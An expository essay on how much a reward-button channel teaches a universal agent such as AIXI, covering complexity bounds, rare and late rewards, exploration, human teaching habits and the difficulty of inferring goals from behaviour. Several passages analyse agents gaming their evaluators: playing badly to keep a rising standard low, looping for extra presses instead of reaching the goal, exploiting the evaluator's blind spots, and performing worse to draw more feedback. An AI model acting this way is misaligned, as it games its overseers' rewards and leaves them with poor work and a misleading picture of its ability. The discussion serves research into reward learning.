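Hutter's comparison of two ways to teach a relation $R$ shows how an agent can do without most of these presses. His simplest case has 18 objects that vary in size (small or big), color (red, green or blue) and shape (square, triangular or round). $R$ pairs each object with each of its properties. The teacher can either show a complete pair as an example, or show an object with a question mark and reward the agent if it answers with one of the object's properties.

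Suppose each of the 18 objects has one of eight invented names, chosen at random. Each name takes 3 bits to specify, so $K(R)$ is about 54 bits. In the first arrangement, the teacher begins with 18 examples, one for each object. The agent learns the names from these without any reward, at 3 bits per example, and then only has to learn that it should answer questions. To answer them, the program that reproduces the examples needs an extension that reads the object in the question, looks up its name and prints it. The extension is the same length whether the list has 18 entries or a million. The rewards only have to distinguish it from alternatives such as "print the name of the previous object". Hutter puts the information this takes at $O(1)$ bits, a constant that does not depend on $R$.

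In the second arrangement the teacher only asks questions. Knowing the names doesn't help a program reproduce the questions, so the shortest programs leave the names out, and the rewards must supply all 54 bits. An agent that tries the names one by one gives an average of 3.5 wrong answers per object before the right one, which makes 81 answers in all, 63 wrong and 18 right. Hutter concludes that learning $R$ by reinforcement takes at least $K(R)$ cycles and often many more, because presses are rare at the start and a missing press then gives the agent little information.

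A reward-only agent is even worse off, because it cannot see the questions. If the objects come up in random order, it can learn which name earns the most presses overall, but it will never connect a name with an object.

Hutter's informal argument assumes that the examples are always correct, that a computable process selects them, and that the agent's actions do not make them harder to describe briefly. He also expects that AIXI will behave nearly optimally only if the environment meets some further condition. But the central point seems sound, since an agent that has already received information through one channel does not need to receive it again through another.

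### After reading a library

The conditional complexity $K(\mu \mid x)$ makes this precise. It is the length of the shortest program that computes $\mu$ given $x$ as an additional input. In the example with the invented names, the relation has a complexity of 54 bits on its own, but close to zero given the 18 examples.

Chernov and colleagues prove that after an observer has seen data $x$ of length $l$, the expected squared errors from then on add up to no more than

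$$\big(K(\mu \mid x) + K(l)\big)\ln 2$$

again apart from a constant. They illustrate the difference with a sequence that repeats one colour image of 512 by 512 pixels for ever. A typical image of this size, with 24 bits per pixel, contains about 6.3 million bits, so Solomonoff's original bound allows millions of errors. Any sensible observer would expect the same image again after seeing it a few times. The new bound reflects this, because the first image already contains everything there is to know. An agent that never saw the image and only received a reward for reproducing it exactly might have to try every possible image.

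Suppose the agent that chooses Anna's paintings has read a large library before she first presses the button, much as present systems are pretrained on text. For an agent that knows nothing, the rule "press for landscapes" is long because it has to specify what distinguishes a landscape from other arrangements of coloured dots. An agent that has read the library and seen its illustrations only needs to know which word Anna has in mind, which takes about 17 bits if the library uses 100,000 words. The agent also learns from the library what people usually hang on their walls. If nine buyers in ten choose one of a hundred roughly equally popular subjects, and landscapes are among them, the description shrinks to about 7 bits.

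This reduction matters most where the number of failures grows exponentially. An agent trying 100,000 words one by one could fail 99,999 times, while one that started with the hundred popular subjects would fail at most 99 times. Hutter argues more generally that even a loose bound such as $2^{K(\mu)}$ becomes useful if the agent first receives enough information $x$ about $\mu$, in any form. The bound then falls to about $2^{K(\mu \mid x)}$, which can be small.

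The term for the length of the data complicates this. Specifying the length of a library of a trillion characters typically takes about 40 bits, which adds a tolerable 28 to a bound on squared errors but multiplies the number of possible failures in an exponential bound by a trillion. Chernov and colleagues therefore prove a second version that replaces the length with a measure of how untypical the data are for the true rule. For typical data, this measure stays small however much the observer has read. The proof needs a stricter form of conditional complexity, in which a program must give the same answer however the data continue, so that it cannot extract hidden information from where the data stop. Their theorems concern an observer, and extending them to an agent that acts would require the kind of result still missing for AIXI.

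The library can shorten only the parts of the rule that its contents are relevant to. If it contains a lot about landscapes but nothing about Anna falling asleep after the third painting, the agent still has to learn about her naps from the presses.

### Which machine measures the length

All these numbers depend on the universal machine that defines $K$, and critics object that one can choose the machine to get almost any result. A machine with a built-in instruction for Anna's taste would give that taste a complexity of a few bits. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* discusses a similar puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. "All emeralds are green" seems simpler than "emeralds are green until 2020 and blue afterwards", but in a language with the word "grue" for "green until 2020 and blue afterwards", the second hypothesis is simpler. Likewise, on some machines, the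 hypothesis that Anna likes landscapes until New Year and portraits from then on would be simpler than the hypothesis that she always likes landscapes.

The standard reply is that changing the machine changes every complexity by at most a constant. If that constant is 20 bits, Solomonoff's limit on the total squared error rises by about 7, while a limit that is exponential in complexity grows by a factor of about a million. The reply is therefore much stronger for observers than for agents that have to search for one right action.

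The damage is limited because no machine can make every taste simple. There are fewer than $2^n$ programs shorter than $n$ bits, so among all rules that differ in $n$ independent yes-or-no details, fewer than one in a thousand can have a program shorter than $n - 10$ bits. The agent's reading also makes the choice of machine less important. If the library contains a manual for another machine's language, a short program can refer to it, so translating between the two machines takes few additional bits.

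Neither point settles how an agent without a library will behave during its first hundred presses, when the choice of machine can outweigh all the evidence. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* calls the search for a class of "natural" machines the most important open problem in universal induction, and probably the hardest. One approach is to list desirable properties and look for machines that have all of them. A more ambitious one is to identify a single best machine.

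### How complex are human goals?

Even with an agreed machine, nobody knows $K$ for what a person wants. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. One can only approach it from above. A program that reproduces Anna's responses shows that their complexity is at most the program's length, but a shorter program might exist.

Suppose a complete account of when an evaluator presses the button would fill a book of a million characters, at 8 bits per character, and could not be shortened. Since each cycle delivers at most one bit, the agent would need at least 8 million cycles to receive it. At one cycle every ten seconds, eight hours a day, this would take more than seven and a half years. If the agent could get all but 1,000 bits from a library, the evaluator could in principle supply the rest in less than three hours. Both figures assume that every press or missing press is as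 informative as possible, which is rarely true in practice.

The bounds are thus of little use for predicting how long an agent will take to teach, but they allow comparisons that hold whatever the complexity $K(R)$ is. The advantage of showing examples before giving verdicts, for instance, grows with $K(R)$.

The complexity in the bounds is also that of the rule behind the presses, which may differ greatly from the complexity of the evaluator's goals. An evaluator can keep the rule short on purpose. Anna could press the button whenever a painting is mostly green, and an agent would learn this rule much faster than her actual taste. The agent could soon predict her presses almost perfectly but learn very little from the rule about which picture she would still enjoy in ten years.

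## When presses are rare, late or missing

A reward button delivers at most one bit per cycle, and real evaluators provide much less. They may press only for outstanding work, wait until a long task is finished, or sometimes leave the room. Rare, late or missing presses slow the agent's learning and can lead the agent to stop looking for better ways to earn a press.

### The information in a rare press

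An event carries more information the less one expects it. If an agent expects a press with probability 1/1000, a press carries about 10 bits and a missing press about 0.0014. The average over both outcomes is the entropy of the button, which for a press with probability $p$ is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The entropy reaches its maximum of one bit at $p = 0.5$. The table shows the minimum time needed to convey a goal pattern of 10,000 bits, with one cycle every ten seconds for eight hours a day.

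| Share of cycles with a press | Bits per cycle | Minimum cycles | Presses in that time | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.469 | about 21,300 | about 2,130 | 7.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | about 124,000 | about 1,240 | 43 |
| 0.001 | 0.0114 | about 877,000 | about 877 | 304 |

The evaluator in the last row presses less than a fifth as often as the one in the first row, but the agent needs almost 88 times as many cycles.

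These figures assume that the agent cannot predict the presses and that each response reflects the evaluator's verdict. A button that is pressed every second cycle, whatever the agent does, soon carries no information. Mistakes also do more damage when presses are rare. Suppose the evaluator responds wrongly at random in one cycle out of ten. If half of the agent's actions are good, each cycle still gives 0.53 bits about the verdict, and 10,000 bits take about 18,800 cycles. If only one action in a hundred is good, eleven presses out of twelve are mistakes, so each cycle gives only 0.025 bits and the agent needs about 400,000 cycles.

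Hutter's advice to reward the better half of an agent's chess moves keeps $p$ close to 0.5. Under a fixed standard, $p$ instead rises as the agent improves. An agent that earns a press in 99 cycles out of 100 receives 0.081 bits per cycle, the same as one that earns a press in one cycle out of 100. In the AAB example, the agent knew the pattern after three letters, so later presses gave it no information. Hutter therefore also recommends starting with simple tasks and moving to harder ones.

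Raising the standard as the agent improves has drawbacks. A move that earned a press last month may earn nothing today, which makes the rule behind the presses longer. Improving also doesn't bring the agent more presses. If the agent plans far enough ahead, it may find that playing badly now keeps the standard low.

### One bit for a long piece of work

In language model training, a verdict can carry very little information compared with the work being judged. A model first learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. In the reinforcement learning that follows, it may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before a checker marks its final answer right or wrong.

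Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that a token of text supplies about 3 bits during most of the first stage. In the second stage, a model again receives at most one bit per attempt, and it receives that much only if it succeeds half the time. A model that writes more than 10,000 tokens per attempt therefore receives less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. For tasks that take a million tokens, it receives less than one bit per million, so learning a goal pattern of 10,000 bits would take at least ten billion tokens.

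In *LoRA Without Regret*, a report by the AI company Thinking Machines on its training experiments, an entire training run of about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts each provides at most 320,000 bits, or at most one bit per attempt. By the same count, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero received at most 5.3 million bits from its 5.3 million attempts.

Training of this kind nevertheless works well, which suggests that a model already trained on a lot of text needs few additional bits. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used rewards to train 13 numbers (208 bits) in a model with more than 7 billion parameters. Its score on a set of school maths problems rose from 76 to 91 per cent. Training the same numbers on worked solutions raised it only to 83 per cent. The size of the gain is uncertain, because the paper also includes a baseline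 from earlier work in which the model scored 88 per cent before this training. Morris and colleagues suggest that rewards work better here because they depend only on whether an answer is right, whereas worked solutions also contain many irrelevant details.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay that its author labels speculative, makes a similar argument but limits it to models already close to the desired behaviour. Learning a language from scratch would require far more bits than rewards provide. Like the agent described earlier that reads a library before the first press, these models start with knowledge that a reward-only agent lacks.

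The number of bits in a verdict is also a poor measure of how much it improves the agent's behaviour. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves that choosing one of $N$ finished candidates conveys at most $\log_2 N$ bits about the standard behind the choice. Someone who picks the best of eight training runs therefore adds at most three bits, but one bit is enough to choose between a perfect candidate and a poor one.

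### Searching for the first press

An agent that must find the one rewarded action among 1,024 receives about 0.011 bits of information from its first attempt. Each failure leaves fewer candidates, so later attempts provide more information, and after about 512 attempts on average the agent has the 10 bits it needs. Hutter calls this environment OnlyOne and points out that the exponential limit on failures is not useful for an agent whose lifetime is much shorter than $2^K$ cycles. If the right action takes 100 bits to describe, the agent will almost certainly never receive a press.

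Hutter's heaven-or-hell environment, in which the first choice decides all later rewards, has the opposite problem. The agent's first reward carries a full bit and reveals which environment it is in, but an agent in hell can't use this knowledge to improve its later rewards.

### A press at the end of the game

In Hutter's chess example, the agent sees the board but receives no reward until the game ends, when it gets 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. This reward comes too late for the agent to learn from it within a single game, so it plays a long series.

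Hutter expects the agent to learn in stages, although he offers no proof. At first it makes many illegal moves. If each of these loses the game, the agent quickly learns which moves are legal, and so learns most of the rules. It then learns to recognise lost positions and the positions that lead to them, so it can delay defeat. Lasting 40 moves against a master would already be an achievement. By this stage the agent may win a game by luck, or guess from the symmetry of chess that checkmating its opponent earns a reward. Once it knows all the rules, it can work out the best moves without further feedback.

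A reward button would make these early stages harder because it cannot send a −1. If the evaluator presses only after a win, a lost game, an unfinished game and an illegal move all bring no reward. The agent has no reason to delay a loss and might prefer to lose quickly to get more chances to win. Until its first win, the agent can learn almost nothing about chess from its rewards.

A reward-only agent can't see the board, but it could still find a winning sequence against an opponent who always answers the same moves in the same way, because the agent's own moves would then determine the position. If the opponent's replies varied, the agent could not tell which position it was in.

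AIXI needs no special method to work out which action earned a late press. "Press if the letter was A" and "press if the letter ten cycles ago was A" are both programs, and the second is only slightly longer. But a delay leaves more possible explanations for the press. If one of 40 moves decided a game, identifying that move takes 5.3 bits of information, and the result provides at most one.

Partial credit can help. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares three ways of rewarding a small language model that answers questions using a search tool. One rewarded only exactly correct answers, and the other two also gave credit for partly correct ones. In all three repetitions, the all-or-nothing reward led to the fewest exactly correct answers after the same amount of training. This may be because the training method compares several attempts at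 the same question, so the model has nothing to learn from if they all score 0. The experiment used only one model and one training set and did not establish this explanation.

Late rewards also raise the question of how far ahead an agent should plan. Hutter describes an environment in which an agent that works for $\sqrt{l}$ consecutive days can then take $l$ days of holiday. It earns no reward on a working day and a reward of 1 on a holiday. With 110 days to live, the best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for 100. With 10,100 days, the best plan is to work for 100 and rest for 10,000. An agent that lives for ever can always do better by working one more day first, so it never takes a holiday and earns nothing. This happens even if the agent knows the rules perfectly.

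A common way to avoid this is to discount later rewards. If each reward counts for 99 per cent of one received a cycle earlier, a press 100 cycles away counts for 37 per cent of an immediate one, and a press 1,000 cycles away for about 0.004 per cent. Such an agent has almost no reason to work for an evaluator who presses that late.

### What a missing press means

The button sends the same reward of 0 whether the evaluator thought the agent did badly, looked away or went home.

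Suppose the evaluator watches in a random share $q$ of cycles and, when watching, presses after every good action and never after a bad one. A good action then goes without a press with probability $1-q$. If $q$ is 0.9, a missing press is ten times as likely after a bad action as after a good one. If $q$ is 0.1, it is only 1.11 times as likely, so the agent has to repeat an action 22 times without a press to gather the same evidence. A single press still proves that an action was good, but an agent with an inattentive evaluator needs a long time to learn which actions are bad.

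Adding a button for "bad" would help, because no press would then mean only that the evaluator wasn't watching. If half of the actions are good and the evaluator watches a tenth of the time, one button provides about 0.05 bits of information per cycle and two buttons provide 0.1.

In reality, absences come in long stretches. If Anna dozes off and misses twenty paintings, the agent learns little more than if she had missed one. It can test whether she is awake by showing her a landscape of a kind she has always pressed for. If she doesn't press, the agent can probably infer little about her taste from the missing presses around that time. The agent loses nothing by running the test if the landscape was its best choice anyway. The test fails only when her absences depend on what the agent would need to vary, as with her regular naps after the third painting.

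Anna may sometimes be pleased with a painting without the agent finding out. Researchers have studied agents that must accept a penalty to observe a reward, and "monitored" decision processes, in which a separate mechanism determines whether the agent sees the reward. In both settings, rewards count towards the agent's total even if it doesn't see them, whereas the AIXI formula counts only numbers that arrive in the register.

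For example, suppose landscapes please Anna 60 per cent of the time, and portraits please her either always or never, with equal probability. Asking her opinion reduces the agent's utility by as much as two pleasing paintings add. Without asking, the agent should show landscapes, since a portrait has only a 50 per cent chance of pleasing her. If it shows one portrait and asks, it can choose the better kind from then on and please her 80 per cent of the time on average. Asking is worthwhile if the agent has at least 12 paintings left to show. AIXI would give no value to a painting that pleased Anna if she didn't press the button.

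### Why AIXI may stop exploring

Hutter expected AIXI's share of wrong choices to fall to zero in every environment relevant to artificial intelligence. Aslanides and colleagues credit Laurent Orseau with showing in 2010 that AIXI does not explore enough for this kind of guarantee to hold in general.

The standard they use is weak asymptotic optimality. Let $V^*_t$ be the discounted reward an agent could expect from cycle $t$ onwards if it knew the environment, and $V^\pi_t$ the reward it can expect from its own policy $\pi$. The average gap must shrink to zero with probability 1:

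$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(V^*_t - V^\pi_t\big) \to 0$$

A small example shows how a Bayesian agent can fail. Printing A brings a press in half of all cycles. The agent assigns a 5 per cent probability to the hypothesis that printing B ten times in a row will make the evaluator press in every cycle afterwards, whatever the agent prints. If the hypothesis is false, printing B brings no presses. The agent would give up about five presses to test it. With a discount factor of 0.99 per cycle, the test is worthwhile only if the hypothesis has a probability above about 11 per cent, so the agent keeps printing A. The responses to A are the same whether or not the hypothesis is true, so the probability stays at 5 per cent. If the hypothesis is true, the agent permanently misses almost half the presses it could have had. Without a discount, it would run the test if it had more than 210 cycles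 left.

Changing the 5 per cent would not solve the general problem. Suppose an agent stops trying B for good after some cycle. Another environment could respond identically up to that cycle but reward B more than A afterwards. The agent would behave the same way there and never discover the change. To do well in both environments, it has to keep trying B, although it can do so less and less often.

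The weights can also make exploration look disastrous. Aslanides and colleagues cite Leike and Hutter's 2015 result that a bad prior can make AIXI perform poorly even in the long run. Suppose an agent has the dogmatic prior described earlier, and its current policy earns a press in one cycle out of ten. Another policy would earn a press in every cycle, but the agent gives probability $h$ to the hypothesis that any departure from its current policy will end all reward. Departing is then worth at most $1-h$ presses per cycle, so the agent stays with its current policy if $h$ is above 0.9. If these are the only two possibilities, a program that predicts disaster and is 4 bits shorter than its rival is enough to keep the agent there, because $h$ is then 16/17, or about 0.94.

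The threat works only if the agent has enough reward to lose. At $h = 16/17$, a policy that earned a press in fewer than one cycle out of 17 would no longer be worth protecting. Occasional presses for poor work may therefore keep the agent on its current policy, and an evaluator who withholds them could eventually make it try something else.

### Ways to keep an agent exploring

A simple remedy is to make the agent choose at random from time to time, but this rarely finds rewards that require several steps. If the agent that prints A chooses a random letter in one cycle out of ten, it prints B in one cycle out of twenty. The chance that it prints B in every one of ten given cycles is about one in ten trillion.

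Thompson sampling explores more systematically. The agent picks one hypothesis at random, with probabilities equal to the hypotheses' current weights, and acts as if that hypothesis were true. It picks again after an effective horizon, which is the number of cycles until the remaining discounted weight falls below a small threshold. With a discount of 99 per cent per cycle and a threshold of 1 per cent, this is 459 cycles. In the example above, the agent would pick the 5 per cent hypothesis about once in 20 draws, so after roughly 9,000 cycles on average it would print ten Bs in a row and find out whether the hypothesis was true.

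BayesExp, another method in the survey by Aslanides and colleagues, adds bursts of exploration to a Bayesian agent such as AIXI. The agent normally maximises reward, but if it expects exploration to teach it more than a threshold amount, it spends one effective horizon trying to learn as much as possible. It measures learning by how much its uncertainty about the hypotheses falls, which keeps it from wasting time on noise. An agent that looked for unlikely inputs instead could keep observing an evaluator who pressed the button according to coin tosses forever, even though the tosses would teach it nothing. Both BayesExp and Thompson sampling use thresholds that fall over time, and both achieve weak asymptotic optimality.

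A Thompson sampling agent and a BayesExp agent do not necessarily learn the same things about the evaluator. In the earlier example, the agent was left with two hypotheses, "always A" and "press whatever the agent prints", each with a probability of one half. Under Thompson sampling, it can print A for ever, because A is a best choice under either hypothesis. A BayesExp agent expects to gain one bit of information by printing B. If this exceeds its threshold, it tries B and learns whether the evaluator rewards that too. Earning as many presses as possible therefore requires less exploration than identifying the goal pattern.

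### The danger of trying everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that an agent that explores enough to guarantee good results in every computable environment will, with probability 1, eventually be destroyed or incapacitated. They assume, roughly, that the true environment never lets the agent get arbitrarily close to the maximum possible reward. If it did, the agent would have nothing more to gain from exploring.

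The argument follows from the need to keep trying B. An action the agent has not tried recently might lead to more reward in some environment that fits its record, and the agent has to try that action to do well there. In the true environment, the same action might destroy the agent, and its earlier experience may not reveal this. Exploring less often only delays the outcome. If each experiment has a one in a thousand chance of being fatal, the agent has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 experiments and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 5,000.

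The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI because AIXI lacks the guarantee. This doesn't make it safe, since it avoids a dangerous action only if its hypotheses make that action look bad. Hutter gives the example of a robot that works perfectly until its battery runs out and then stops for ever. Its rewards contain no sign of the problem early enough for it to learn about recharging. He concludes that an autonomous robot needs some built-in abilities just to survive, and compares these to the reflexes of animals and the protected childhood of humans.

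Many theories of reinforcement learning avoid the problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake. Cohen, Catt and Hutter instead propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn a lot, and it is guaranteed only to eventually perform at least about as well as the mentor. Besides a reward button, this approach needs someone to act in the agent's place and a way for the agent to see what they do.

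An evaluator who has only a button can still make some mistakes reversible. If Anna keeps pressing for every landscape she likes, even after an ugly portrait, the agent loses at most one press by trying a portrait.

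## From what people reward to what they want

Suppose the reward channel works perfectly, with the evaluator watching every cycle and pressing the button exactly when they approve of what the agent did. The agent can then learn from the presses what the evaluator approves of, within the limits described so far. But people who teach with rewards do more than grade each action, and their approval may be a poor guide to what they want.

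### The verdicts of person A

Hutter's painting example belongs to a list of tasks in which an agent searches for the option with the best score. To find the shortest route through a set of towns, the agent can use a computer to calculate the length of any route. To find the cheapest way to build a car, it can often use a model to estimate the cost. Finding a molecule that tastes like strawberries requires accurate physics, which may not be available. To score paintings, the agent has only the verdicts of the viewer, whom Hutter calls person A.

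Hutter describes A's taste as a function that gives each painting one number. The agent he defines for such search tasks therefore assigns zero probability to any record in which the same painting receives two different scores. If A is in a bad mood on Tuesday and gives a painting a lower score than on Monday, none of the agent's hypotheses fits. AIXI has no such rule built in. It has to learn from the record that scores depend only on the painting, so it can equally well learn that they drop on Tuesdays.

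AIXI therefore copes better with a real person, but it learns A's verdicts with all their flaws. If A can't tell a print from an oil painting across the room, the agent learns that the two earn the same reward. If A overrates anything in a gilded frame, the agent chooses gilded frames. Hutter expects AIXI to exploit a chess opponent's weaknesses once past moves have revealed them, and it would exploit A's in the same way.

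### How people give rewards

Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal found that people use rewards partly to guide what a learner does next, and that they give more positive than negative feedback. Both habits make a press harder to interpret. A press meant as guidance comes before the action it refers to. Suppose also that Anna presses for every good painting and, to be encouraging, for three in ten poor ones. A press is then only 3.3 times as likely after a good painting as after a poor one, but if she doesn't press, the painting must have been poor.

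In *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked what teachers expect a reward to do. A teacher may offer rewards as incentives and expect the learner to collect as many as possible. Or a teacher may use a reward to signal "that was right" and expect the learner to work out the intended behaviour.

To find out which it is, Ho and colleagues had people train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. The map had nine tiles, and the correct route was up, up, right, right. In the first experiment, 40 people recruited online each watched 24 dogs make a single move. After each move, they chose a response on a scale that ran from a mild electric shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats.

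If teachers intend rewards as incentives, they should make sure that a dog can't earn more by walking in circles than by going home. But 36 of the 39 people with usable data gave feedback that would have rewarded a dog for walking in a loop. This result takes into account what each person thought the dog would prefer, such as whether two praises would make up for two scoldings. One six-step loop through the garden earned an average of 1.2 points, on a scale where the largest reward for a single step was 1. In a repeat with 80 other people, half used a scale with only physical treatment, such as shocks and biscuits, and half used a scale with only words. The feedback rewarded loops for 36 of the 40 people in the first group and 35 of the 40 in the second.

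The participants in the first experiment taught in different ways. Fifteen rewarded correct steps and punished wrong ones. Sixteen rewarded any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house. The other eight fell into several smaller groups.

Teachers also gave smaller rewards as a dog improved. In a second set of experiments, each person trained one dog that was programmed to improve whatever the person did. After two days of perfect behaviour, the six-step loop still earned 0.67 points on average. In a longer version with 41 people, the loop's total was no longer clearly different from zero after seven perfect days, although the correct steps along the path still earned rewards. This is consistent with MacGlashan and colleagues' finding that feedback depends on the learner's current policy, so a beginner may be praised for something that would earn an expert no praise.

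People also change the kind of feedback they give. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), 104 pairs of people played a teaching game in which the teacher could write messages. Teachers first described what was desirable, and judged the learner's actions more often as the learner's score improved. With only a reward button, they would have had to start by judging actions.

In their last set of experiments, Ho and colleagues had 540 people train learners that responded to their feedback. Each person trained one of four kinds of reward maximiser or one of two kinds of learner that interpreted rewards as signals. In all three versions of the experiment, people taught every kind of learner to stay on the path, but they were much more successful at getting the signal-interpreting learners to the house. The reward maximisers tended to circle for more rewards, and algorithms that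 were better at maximising reward were harder to train. Teachers did not respond to the circling by cutting the rewards for the steps along the way.

The participants taught simulated dogs and children on one small map, and they lost nothing by giving feedback, so a parent or a professional trainer might act differently. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people also treat punishment as a message, and expect a harmless punishment that communicates something to work as well as a harmful one. Two of the researchers also worked on the dog experiments, so this is related evidence rather than an independent replication. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020) describes the same problem, in which learners collect unlimited reward without finishing the task.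 It adds that people teach simple concepts by example almost ideally, but do not generally teach or learn like ideal Bayesian agents.

### When the teacher gives no feedback

Loftin and colleagues studied what it means when a teacher gives no feedback. One teacher might praise correct actions and ignore mistakes, while another scolds mistakes and ignores correct actions. Silence then means "wrong" from the first teacher and "right" from the second. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that Loftin and colleagues therefore treat feedback as depending on both the behaviour the teacher wants and the teacher's strategy.

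When an evaluator can only give rewards, a missing button press can have opposite meanings. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* describes a "diminishing returns" strategy, in which a trainer rewards a correct action at first and less over time. A beginner who gets no press has probably made a mistake, while an expert may get none because the evaluator takes good work for granted. An agent that maximises presses might then get more of them by doing worse. In one experiment the paper describes, researchers made an agent behave worse whenever its trainer gave less feedback. The agent received more feedback but performed less well.

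### Learning the teacher's habits

A universal agent can learn all these habits if a program can describe them. For example, a program can describe "press if this painting is better than the last ten" or "stop pressing after five good paintings in a row". Each habit makes the rule behind the presses longer, so the agent has to learn more before it can predict them.

An agent that already knew how people usually teach would need less information from the button presses. Of the 39 dog trainers, fifteen belonged to one large group and sixteen to another. Telling the agent that a trainer belongs to a particular one of these groups would take less than 1.4 bits, although the agent would still have to learn how that trainer differs from the rest of the group. A reward-only agent has no record of other trainers, so it has to work out both the strategy and the trainer's version of it from the presses.

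A universal agent can understand what its teacher wants and still do something else that earns more reward. Suppose someone teaches a virtual dog using only a button, which they press after every correct step, including a step out of the garden and back onto the path. The day ends after ten steps or when the dog enters the house. Going straight home earns four presses. The dog can instead walk up, up and right, then down into the garden, left onto the path, and up and right again. Those seven steps earn six presses, and repeating the loop until the day ends brings the total to eight. Even with exact knowledge of the route the teacher had in mind, AIXI would choose eight presses over four, because it uses its knowledge of the teacher only to predict and collect presses.

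The teacher could prevent this by pressing only when the dog reaches the house. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, a teacher who gave a large reward for arriving along the path and punished detours succeeded with all six kinds of learner. But pressing only on arrival makes presses rare, and the agent has to find the whole route before it gets any reward. It also requires the teacher to think about incentives, which most participants apparently did not do.

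### One behaviour, many possible goals

Even an agent that wanted to find out what a person wants would face a problem that more presses of the reward button can't solve. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* illustrates this with a simple machine that can press a left button or a right button. The machine keeps pressing left, but whenever someone else presses a third button, X, it switches to its other button. After many turns, it shuts down. This describes its program completely, so there is nothing more to discover about its behaviour.

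The machine might want to press left as often as possible, in which case pressing X resembles forcing brain surgery on it. Or it might want to press right, and X frees it from a constraint, like freeing a person from tiresome social obligations. Or X might change which button gives it pleasure, so that it always does what it wants. All three accounts predict the same behaviour. One reader of the essay pointed out that the machine might also want nothing, or want as many presses of either button as possible.

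Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, extend the argument to people. Let $\pi$ be a person's policy, meaning what they would do in every possible situation. Let $R$ be their goals, written as a function that assigns a value to each action in each situation, and let $p$ be the planner, which turns goals into behaviour and contains all the person's skills and biases. Then

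$$\pi = p(R)$$

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that an observer knows $\pi$ perfectly, which is far more than a reward-only agent could learn from presses. The observer wants to recover $R$ but doesn't know $p$, and many pairs $(p, R)$ fit the same behaviour. For Anna, these pairs include the following.

| What Anna wants | How she turns it into behaviour |
|---|---|
| A picture she will enjoy for years | She tries to choose well but is swayed by first impressions |
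| Exactly what she does in every situation | Perfectly rationally |
| The opposite of what she does | By always choosing the worst action |
| Nothing | Without regard to any goal |

The list could go on, because for any goal, there is a planner that ignores the goal and produces Anna's actual behaviour. Her behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any goal. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to an agent that acts without knowing the goal. Whatever the agent does, there is some possible goal under which its loss is at least half the largest loss any policy could cause under any goal.

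### Why simplicity does not pick the right goal

A universal agent prefers short programs, but the most sensible account of Anna need not be the shortest. Suppose that account takes 5,000 bits and includes her planner and her goals. A program that contains it might need another 50 bits to apply the planner to the goals and calculate everything Anna does. Another 50 bits might be enough to define different goals, with a value of 1 for whatever Anna does and 0 for everything else. The account on which Anna always does exactly what she wants therefore takes at most about 5,100 bits. It may take far fewer, because it doesn't have to specify which of her actions are mistakes.

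Simplicity can't determine whether Anna wants something or its opposite, either. If we reverse both her goals and her planner, her behaviour stays the same. Describing an Anna who wants the opposite and always fails to get it takes only slightly more or fewer bits than describing the original Anna. Since both descriptions predict the same behaviour, no observation can change their relative probability.

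These results, like the earlier limits on errors, hold only for a reasonable choice of programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also find that the problem remains under measures of simplicity that penalise slow programs.

They prove that the sensible account is at most slightly shorter than its rivals, but not that it is much longer. They expect it to be longer, partly because it must specify how strong each bias is. In one cited experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The authors also point out that judgements of what is rational differ between cultures and individuals, and even for the same person over time. This seems to me the better argument, because an account that depends on who is judging Anna contains information that is not in her behaviour. The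 problem of reversed goals exists whether or not the sensible account is longer.

AIXI doesn't need to separate Anna's goals from her biases to predict when she will press the button, so the result doesn't affect its ability to do that. But it means that good predictions, even from the simplest programs, may not reveal what she wants.

### Adding assumptions about people

People can usually work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions. An agent could start with them too, but it couldn't derive them from observation alone.

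One common assumption is that people are noisily rational. They choose an action $a$ with a probability that rises with its value to them, $V(a)$:

$$P(a) \propto e^{V(a)}$$

If pressing for a painting is worth 2.2 more to Anna than not pressing, for instance, she presses nine times out of ten. This assumption rules out that Anna always chooses the worst option. It allows for occasional mistakes, but not for mistakes she makes every time. Suppose Anna presses for twenty dull paintings in a row because they have gilded frames. If she didn't want them and pressed by mistake one time in ten, the probability of twenty presses in a row would be $10^{-20}$, so the agent would conclude that she wants dull paintings in gilded frames.

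More flexible models include specific biases, such as giving too little weight to the future, and infer the biases and goals together. Armstrong and Mindermann hope a few minimal assumptions will be enough to infer the rest from data.

Readers of Armstrong's essay disagreed about how much one has to assume. One argued that obvious constraints rule out most of the absurd goals. For example, a person who picks up a knife and makes a sandwich probably did not want to stab themselves. Armstrong agreed that particular goals are easy to reject, but replied that many wrong ones would remain, many of them simpler than the right one. He thought that collecting enough constraints would amount to writing out the person's goals by hand.

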